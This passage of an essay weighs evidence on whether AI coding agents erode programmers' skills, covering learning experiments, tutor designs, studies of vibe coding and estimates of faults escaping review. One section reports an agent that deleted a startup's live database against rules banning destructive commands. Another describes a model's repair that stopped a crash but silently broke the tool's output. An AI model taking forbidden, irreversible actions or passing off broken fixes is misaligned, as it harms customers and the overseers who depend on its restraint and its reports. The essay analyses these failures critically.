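- answer questions about the code
- trace the code and predict the values of variables ("Trace-and-Predict")
- work out each step before seeing the line that carries it out ("Lead-and-Reveal").

For `summarise`, a student using Lead-and-Reveal might first answer a question about what the program must track to calculate an average, and only then see the lines that set the total and count to zero.

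In the first experiment, 82 students from a data structures course used one of these versions or a plain one that showed the code with an explanation. They did four tasks this way, then wrote two similar programs without AI. In the second, 42 students used the plain version and improved forms of the two most promising techniques, each on a different topic. They then filled in missing lines of code without AI.

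| Version | Score without AI, first experiment | Score without AI, second experiment | Time with AI, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32 | 58 | 8 min |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58 | 55 | 14 min |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54 | 64 | 21 min |

None of the differences in scores was statistically significant. In the first experiment, Lead-and-Reveal came close to the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.058), but the researchers used a stricter one of 0.007 because they were making seven comparisons. In the second experiment, it had the lowest average score of the three. So neither technique has clearly beaten showing students the code.

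Both experiments could have missed a useful benefit. The first had 82 participants in groups of 10 or 11, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed 153. In the second, the three topics were closely related ways of storing items in order, so what students learned with one version could have helped them on the tests for the others.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues still call Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique, partly because students judged their own ability more accurately after using it. The correlation between their confidence and their test scores was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the plain version and 0.15 for Trace-and-Predict. These figures are too close to show a real difference. The p-value reported for the 0.26 correlation is 0.017, which fits 84 observations better than 42. With 42, it would be about 0.10, so the analysis seems to have counted each student's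 two tests separately.

The effect on time is much clearer. Lead-and-Reveal took 1.82 times as long as the plain version, and Trace-and-Predict took 2.66 times as long. A student could have done nearly two plain tasks in the time one took with Lead-and-Reveal, and the second task might have taught her just as much. Nobody in either experiment trained without AI, so the results also can't show whether any of the techniques teaches as much as writing the code oneself.

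The type of task probably affects how much people learn. Students called retyping "extremely annoying" and tedious, and it took about 17 minutes in the first experiment, versus 10 for the plain version. Shen and Tamkin's participants didn't seem to learn from retyping either. Puzzles look more promising. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that Hou and colleagues found students learned more when an assistant gave them its solution as scrambled lines than when it just gave them the code.

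### An agent that sets its user questions

These experiments added extra work to every task, which a busy engineer would be unlikely to accept. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIELD, a system meant to teach engineers without interrupting them. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, built a prototype that runs alongside Claude Code.

They illustrate it with a developer who asks Claude Code to fix how a payment program retries failed messages. The agent replaces fixed waiting times with waits that grow after each failure and vary randomly, so that many failed messages don't all return at the same moment. SHIELD then works as follows:

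1. Claude Code records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
2. SHIELD picks out the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the developer already knows. It first builds this map from code she wrote herself.
3. If a concept seems new to her, complex enough and useful elsewhere, SHIELD adds a question to a list that she can open when she likes. Here, it asks for the main idea behind the new waiting times.
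4. It assesses her answer and, if she has only partly understood, writes a short lesson about this change.
5. After the lesson, it asks another question and updates the map.

*Agents That Teach* is a design proposal, and Mehra and colleagues haven't yet tested whether anyone learns from the design. They mention "promising feedback" from demonstrations inside their company and leave user studies to future work. Their claim that productivity and learning can complement each other is therefore untested.

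The design sensibly limits what it asks about, because people would soon learn to ignore a system that asked about everything, and an experienced engineer doesn't need a lesson on lists. But an engineer with a deadline can leave the questions unanswered forever. The map may also overestimate what she knows, because she may have forgotten things she used in her own code years ago. More importantly, she gets the question after the agent has solved the problem, so she practises explaining the solution, which may do little for her ability to find or write one.

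A trial could give half of a company's engineers SHIELD and the other half only the agent. After a few months, everyone would solve problems involving concepts from their own recent work, without using AI. Researchers would also need to record how many of SHIELD's questions the engineers answered, because the test scores would be the same whether engineers ignored the questions or answered them and learned nothing.

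### Learning modes, oral explanation and work without AI

Some commercial assistants have a learning mode. ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions, and Claude Code has a setting that leaves some of the code for the user to write. The controlled evidence described above comes from tutors that researchers built. It supports the idea behind these modes but can't show how much people learn from a particular product, especially if they can switch the learning mode off. *Learning, Not Just Coding* (Sapoglu and Mohamed, 2026) describes an assistant with three such modes and compares it with an ordinary one, but only on invented scenarios. The comparison can show whether the replies look more like teaching, but it can't show whether students learn from them.

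Ed Frederici of Appfire recommends that developers give an "oral defense" of the AI code they accept, according to IT Brew. He believes this keeps their skills in use but cites no test of it. Two controlled experiments tested a similar idea, but software judged the explanations instead of a colleague. In one of them, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' first experiment, students who had to answer questions about the code did not score significantly higher than students who could use it without answering any.

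*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) compared 78 people who worked by hand, with unrestricted AI, or with AI behind an "Explanation Gate". The third group had to explain the generated code to an AI judge before they could add it to their program. Sankaranarayanan concludes that learning tools must impose this kind of friction.

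When programmers explain code aloud to a colleague instead of typing an explanation, they can't easily paste in a reply from an AI, as one newcomer did to a Google Summer of Code mentor. The colleague can also ask follow-up questions about the program's purpose.

The third remedy is to do some work without AI. Cassidy Williams of GitHub told IT Brew that developers who want to keep their manual skills can continue writing code by hand, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to take manual control in every shift. This is plausible, since people generally keep skills they use, but it is only advice.

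An experiment with patent lawyers suggests that employers could test this remedy. Yao describes a three-month study by Autor and colleagues in which some lawyers drafted with AI and others without. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of their results were either good or poor.

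### Two ways to learn an unfamiliar library

Suppose a developer who has never used Trio has to collect temperatures from many weather stations at once, without waiting more than five seconds for any of them. She delegates the whole task to an agent, which writes this:

```python
async def fetch(station, readings):
    with trio.move_on_after(5):
        readings[station] = await request_temperature(station)

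async def fetch_all(stations):
    readings = {}
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        for station in stations:
            nursery.start_soon(fetch, station, readings)
    return readings
```

The program works when the developer tries it, even with a slow station, and she approves it within ten minutes. Some weeks later, one station refuses the connection and the program loses every station's readings. `move_on_after` handles only slow replies. Any other error in one function makes the nursery cancel the rest and pass the error on, so `fetch_all` never returns the readings it has already collected. She has to work this out during a failure, in a library she has never really used.

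She could instead try writing the code herself first. She reads Trio's introduction, writes a version for two stations and puts `fetch(station, readings)` inside `start_soon`, which raises a TypeError. Shen and Tamkin's control group ran into more errors like this and learned more than the group with AI. That is good evidence for writing the code oneself, but weaker evidence for trying first and then using AI, because the control group never had the assistant. Tran-Le and colleagues cite research in which people learned more from AI advice when they had to make their own decision first.

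She then asks the assistant why Trio rejects the call. The evidence for asking questions instead of requesting solutions is fairly good. It includes the results with hints in the mathematics trial and most of the experiments that Contractor and Reyes identified. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also describe nutrition experiments in which people learned more from AI explanations that came without a recommendation.

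A ten-week study of 32 students learning React, a library for building web pages, had similar results. InfoQ reports that students who used AI more to write or debug code got lower grades, while using it for explanations was not significantly linked to grades. Like the findings on Shen and Tamkin's six patterns of use, this is only a correlation, and it may arise because struggling students ask for more code.

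A student who asks an AI assistant for help should tell it not to write the program, because even narrow questions often produced full solutions in *Observing Without Doing* (2025), a study of how students use AI for programming assignments.

Once the program works, she explains it by predicting what will happen if a station refuses the connection. She expects to lose only that station's reading. When she runs the test, the whole program fails, and she learns how nurseries handle errors before it matters. The evidence for this step is mixed. The experiments on tracing code and answering questions about it found no significant benefit, though they were small.

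Finally, she modifies `fetch` so that it records `None` for a failed connection and keeps the other readings. The children who learned Python with Codex also modified every program, and they did well without AI afterwards, though this step may not be the reason.

These studies tested the steps separately, if at all, so the benefit of the whole routine is unknown. The easiest way to test it would be to repeat Shen and Tamkin's experiment with a third group that must follow the routine, and give everyone a second quiz some weeks later.

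### Why people avoid the slower way

In the example, delegation takes ten minutes and the routine might take an hour. The developer and her employer notice the extra time immediately, but any benefit comes later and is hard to measure. The mathematics students who used GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less.

People also dislike being slowed down. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before they accepted AI recommendations reduced over-reliance, but people rated these designs less favourably than ones that let them rely on the AI too much. In the second experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 15 of the 42 students were reluctant to use Trace-and-Predict. The students in *Observing Without Doing* often turned to AI at the first sign of difficulty. An optional learning mode will therefore mostly attract people who already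 want to learn, and those who need it most may never turn it on.

Schools can use exams to give students a reason to practise, as AI-free programming contests do for the people who enter them. A 2026 MIT committee cited by Yao suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment bans it. Because students misjudge how much they have learned, short tests without AI throughout the course would help them find out before the final exam.

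Employers have less reason to act, because they pay for working software and an engineer who learns a library at their expense can take the knowledge to a competitor. Showing people what their AI use costs might change how they use it. Yao cites Wang and Lee's analysis of 1.8 million prompts, in which users who could see this cost guided the model with more detailed prompts instead of leaving it to search for a solution. But writing a detailed prompt isn't the same as practising, and cheaper models would weaken the effect.

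It may be more realistic to use the slower way only for selected work, such as libraries that are new to the engineer and code she may have to repair in an emergency. Suppose she has one such task a month, and it takes two hours with an ordinary assistant. If the slower way takes 1.82 times as long, as Lead-and-Reveal did, it adds a little over an hour and a half, or about 1% of her working time. If it takes six times as long, as in the Trio example, it adds ten hours, or about 6%. Many employers would accept 1%, but they would probably want better evidence that the method works before accepting 6%.

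## Whether the loss matters if the agents keep improving

An employer might refuse to spend even 1% of working time preserving a skill that nobody will need. Programmers have lost skills before without disaster, and writing code by hand could be next. There are four arguments for not worrying about the loss: agents are a new kind of compiler, they will always be available, specifying and judging software will replace coding, and better agents will need less checking.

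### Compilers and the loss of assembly skill

Programmers once wrote in assembly, which spells out each step for the processor. Compilers, which translate languages such as COBOL and C into those steps, made this skill rare. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Anil Dash (2026) remembers older programmers who at first checked the assembly their tools produced, then learned to trust the tools and stopped looking. A few experts still tune assembly by hand, for example to get the most out of a games console. Dash expects writing elegant Python to become a similarly specialised skill.

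In his version of the future, teams write specifications, give the agents enough context and test the results without reading the code. A named person is accountable for some of the tests.

Losing the older skill may even have helped the profession. In a history of compilers, Haldar describes how companies could train ordinary people to be useful COBOL programmers within months, while the job shifted towards analysing problems and designing programs. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar considers programming in plain language another large step in the same direction as compilers.

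Some lost skills are never missed. In BLOG@CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers*, the computer scientist Carlos Baquero recalls the comptometer, a mechanical calculator whose operators could add up a list faster than anyone can today. Schools trained more than 20,000 operators a year in the 1920s, but shops now scan barcodes instead.

The comparison with compilers has a serious flaw, however, because an agent has to interpret what it is asked to do. When Python runs `total / count` in the `summarise` function, it divides the total by the count. Anything else would be a bug in Python, and one repair would fix it for everybody. But if a programmer asks an agent to "average the readings", the agent has to decide whether to skip missing readings, count them as zero or stop with an error. Each is a reasonable interpretation of the request, and the agent may choose differently next time.

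An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits objects in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that language models, unlike compilers, aren't guaranteed to preserve a program's meaning when they change its form. He also stresses that the same prompt can produce different code each time. Haldar calls that complaint "not even wrong", because all engineering combines unreliable parts.

Haldar is right that unpredictability alone doesn't settle the matter. The programmer geohot (2025) points out in *ai coding* that different versions of a compiler can also give different outputs. But they are all meant to follow the written definition of the language, and English has no such definition. Engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts if they can tell when a part has failed. They can check a compiler's output against the language's definition, but to check an agent's output,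 somebody has to know what the program was supposed to do.

Having several agents do the same job helps only if they make different mistakes. The Trail of Bits engineer asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds 1 to a number into Python. All three gave the same answer, with no warning that C's integers have a maximum size, beyond which C doesn't define the result, while Python's can keep growing. It is debatable whether this changed the program's meaning, since the two versions agree wherever C defines the result. But the original programmer may have relied on what a particular compiler did at the limit, which the models could not have determined from the code.

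The order of events also matters. Programmers stopped reading assembly after they had come to trust compilers. But Baquero warns on BLOG@CACM that skills often disappear before the systems that depend on them, and gives the example of all the COBOL still in use.

### Working when the agent is unavailable

A programmer who never learns assembly can safely assume she will always have a compiler, because it runs on her own computer. But most coding agents depend on a company's servers. Balepur and colleagues mention outages and confidential work as situations in which programmers may have to manage without AI.

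Most outages probably do little harm, because an engineer can usually wait a few hours. An outage is more serious when her own service fails at the same time and she has to repair code she has never read. Confidential work can last for years, but an employer could assign it to a few people who have kept their skills, much as specialists still write assembly.

Running a model on the company's own computers would solve both problems. Dash recommends doing this with inexpensive open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly because he distrusts the large AI companies. In February 2026 he thought these models could handle many smaller jobs but not yet everything a substantial application needs. As they improve, the argument from outages will get weaker.

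The best-known study of programmers losing access to an AI tool is also fairly reassuring. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied 36,000 GitHub users around Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. Experienced developers were about as productive as before, apart from minor slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But a ban on coding agents today could have a very different effect, because ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so nobody had depended on it for years, and it didn't edit users' programs for them.

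### Programming knowledge and results with agents

If specification and judgement replace coding, it matters whether people can do them well without knowing how to program. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested this with 100 students in Zurich. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI without looking at the code. The researchers hid all the code from the students, so being able to read code gave nobody a direct advantage.

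The students explored sample applications, such as a meal planner, then prompted an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to copy or extend them. They had no written specification to paste in, so they had to work out what to ask for. They also took a 12-question computer science test, a reasoning test and a writing test in which they explained a technical concept to a non-expert.

| | Correlation with the quality of the applications | After adjusting for reasoning scores |
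|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 (p < 0.001) | 0.28 (p = 0.005) |
| Writing | 0.29 (p = 0.003) | 0.19 (p = 0.066) |

A correlation of 0.39 means that students who scored one standard deviation above average in computer science built applications about 0.39 standard deviations better than average. That is a moderate advantage, and many students with weaker knowledge still did well. Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the advantage, because frequent users of language models scored no higher in computer science and did slightly worse at vibe coding.

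Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break problems into parts, or give them the vocabulary for better prompts. They do not claim that computer science caused the better results. The short reasoning test was not very reliable, so adjusting for it may not have removed all of the effect of general ability. The computer science test covered definitions, tracing code and completing code, so an engineer who forgets Python's syntax but can still trace a program might lose little of this advantage.

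By contrast, nearly all the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study built good websites, regardless of how much web programming they already knew, but they could copy written criteria into their prompts. Programming knowledge may therefore matter less when someone else has already written a good specification and the agent can easily carry it out.

The best evidence that coding skill is becoming less important comes from Anthropic, which sells coding agents. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript, guessed the user's occupation, rated their expertise at the task and judged whether they had succeeded. Success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

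In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Expertise at the task made a bigger difference. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the others. Anthropic concludes that knowing a subject well matters more than being able to write code. It gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must enforce.

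This supports the harmless view, but less strongly than the number of sessions suggests. Anthropic's measure of expertise includes technical knowledge, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. People outside software may have attempted easier programs, and some can presumably code. The model also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, partly by looking at whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Most importantly, code can pass its tests and still contain a hidden fault, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the code after the session.

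Engineers might lose out even if their employers don't. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport fears that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code and will leave fewer, worse-paid jobs. One of his readers replied that specifying an application well is hard and that people who can do it will earn more. Anthropic's figures offer some support for both views, since a software background made little difference to success but expertise at the task made a big difference.

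Other evidence suggests that people learn to write precise specifications by doing technical work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two trial days in industry. Engineers using AI matched or beat their results without it on both days in only one task, which involved highly repetitive code for robot movements they already understood. Their inexperience with agents also held them back. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study of 19 developers in which those who split a task into parts did better than those who handed over all of it. The agent mainly lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, and did better when developers supplied it.

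People may also stop writing specifications. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed about 33 students on an assignment in which agents wrote both the specification and the code. Of these, 61% were confident that they could instruct an agent to get the result they wanted, but only 36% were confident that they could assess whether its code was correct. More than half doubted that they could debug an error without help. These are self-assessments, but they fit the idea that directing an agent is easier to learn than judging its work.

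Experienced engineers may keep their judgement longer than their fluency in writing code. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes taking a coding test after more than a decade of programming. He could have taught the solution to someone else but couldn't write it, and gave up. If his account is accurate, he had lost mostly the part of the skill that an agent can supply. But he had built his understanding by writing code for years, so his experience can't show whether someone who starts with agents will acquire it.

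The Trail of Bits engineer gives an example of judgement that depended on knowing a program well. He had written Vendetect, a tool that looks for copied code. When it crashed for another developer, Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the developer's computer couldn't tell apart. Tests exposed the bad repair, as Dash would hope, but finding the cause took an engineer who knew why the original function was safe and could debug the crash himself.

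### An agent that deleted a company's database

Better agents can also do more damage when they misjudge what they are allowed to do. On 24 April 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

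The details come mostly from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and the reports don't fully agree. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the agent as misinterpreting an instruction to clean up unused resources. But the same article includes the agent's explanation, according to which nobody had asked it to delete anything. It had run into a problem with login details and guessed that deleting a storage volume would affect only a test copy of the system. Its rules banned destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody disputes the deletion.

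A high score on programming tasks doesn't show that an agent will stay within its instructions. This agent deleted the volume in seconds, which a weaker one might not have worked out how to do, but it didn't check what the command would affect. One incident can't show how often this happens, and agents may follow their instructions more reliably as they improve.

Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that Crane put more blame on the systems around the agent. The access key granted far too many permissions, the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation, and the recent backups were on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup and had to reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

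Somebody who understood the system could have prevented this by restricting the agent's access and keeping the backups elsewhere. Being able to write Python quickly wouldn't have prevented it. The incident supports the claim that judgement matters more than coding, but not that a capable agent makes judgement unnecessary.

### Counting the faults that escape

Malouf asks whether AI will improve fast enough to make up for what engineers forget. Some evidence suggests that code from good agents already holds up well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 proposed changes from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors through review and 90 days of maintenance. Projects reversed changes from OpenAI's Codex half as often as changes by people, but they reversed changes from another agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often. The five agents together introduced fewer signs of security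 problems than people did.

These results don't show that reviewers can be less careful. The agents may have received easier tasks, and the reversal rates include only changes that had already passed review. Some faults take longer than 90 days to appear. The study leaves open whether reviewers can keep up as agents propose more changes.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 10% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults. The number that escape is:

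escaped faults = changes × share faulty × (1 − share caught)

That gives 100 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 a month. Later, the team has better agents, and only 4% of changes are faulty:

| Changes per month | Share faulty | Share caught | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 60% | 4.0 |
| 300 | 4% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 300 | 4% | 40% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 4% | 40% | 2.4 |

If the team triples its output, more faults escape than before, even though the agents are much better and the reviewers are just as good. If the reviewers also get worse, the number rises to 7.2. If the reviewers get worse but the team still makes only 100 changes, 2.4 faults escape, so the better agents more than make up for the lost skill.

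With 300 changes and reviewers who catch only 40% of faults, the agents would have to cut the share of faulty changes to about 2.2% to bring the number of escaped faults back to 4. They might do so if they keep improving quickly. The team might also accept 7.2 escaped faults in exchange for three times as much work, since the rate has fallen from 4 to 2.4 per 100 changes. That could be a good choice for a company adding small features to many separate websites, but a bad one if every change goes into the same payment system.

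The quantities in the formula also affect one another. Tripling the number of changes leaves reviewers a third of the time for each, and better agents may make mostly subtle mistakes, like the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. A fall from 60% to 40% could therefore happen without anyone losing skill.

Finally, the total harm depends on how much damage each fault does. If only 2.4 faults escape but each does twice as much damage as before, the team is worse off than when 4 escaped. This could happen if people respond to better agents by giving them access to live systems, as PocketOS did. If a team limits the damage with restricted permissions, separate backups and changes that are easy to undo, losing some skill at finding faults may do it little harm. Where an escaped fault could delete customers' records or send out payments, even a small loss of skill could do serious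 harm.
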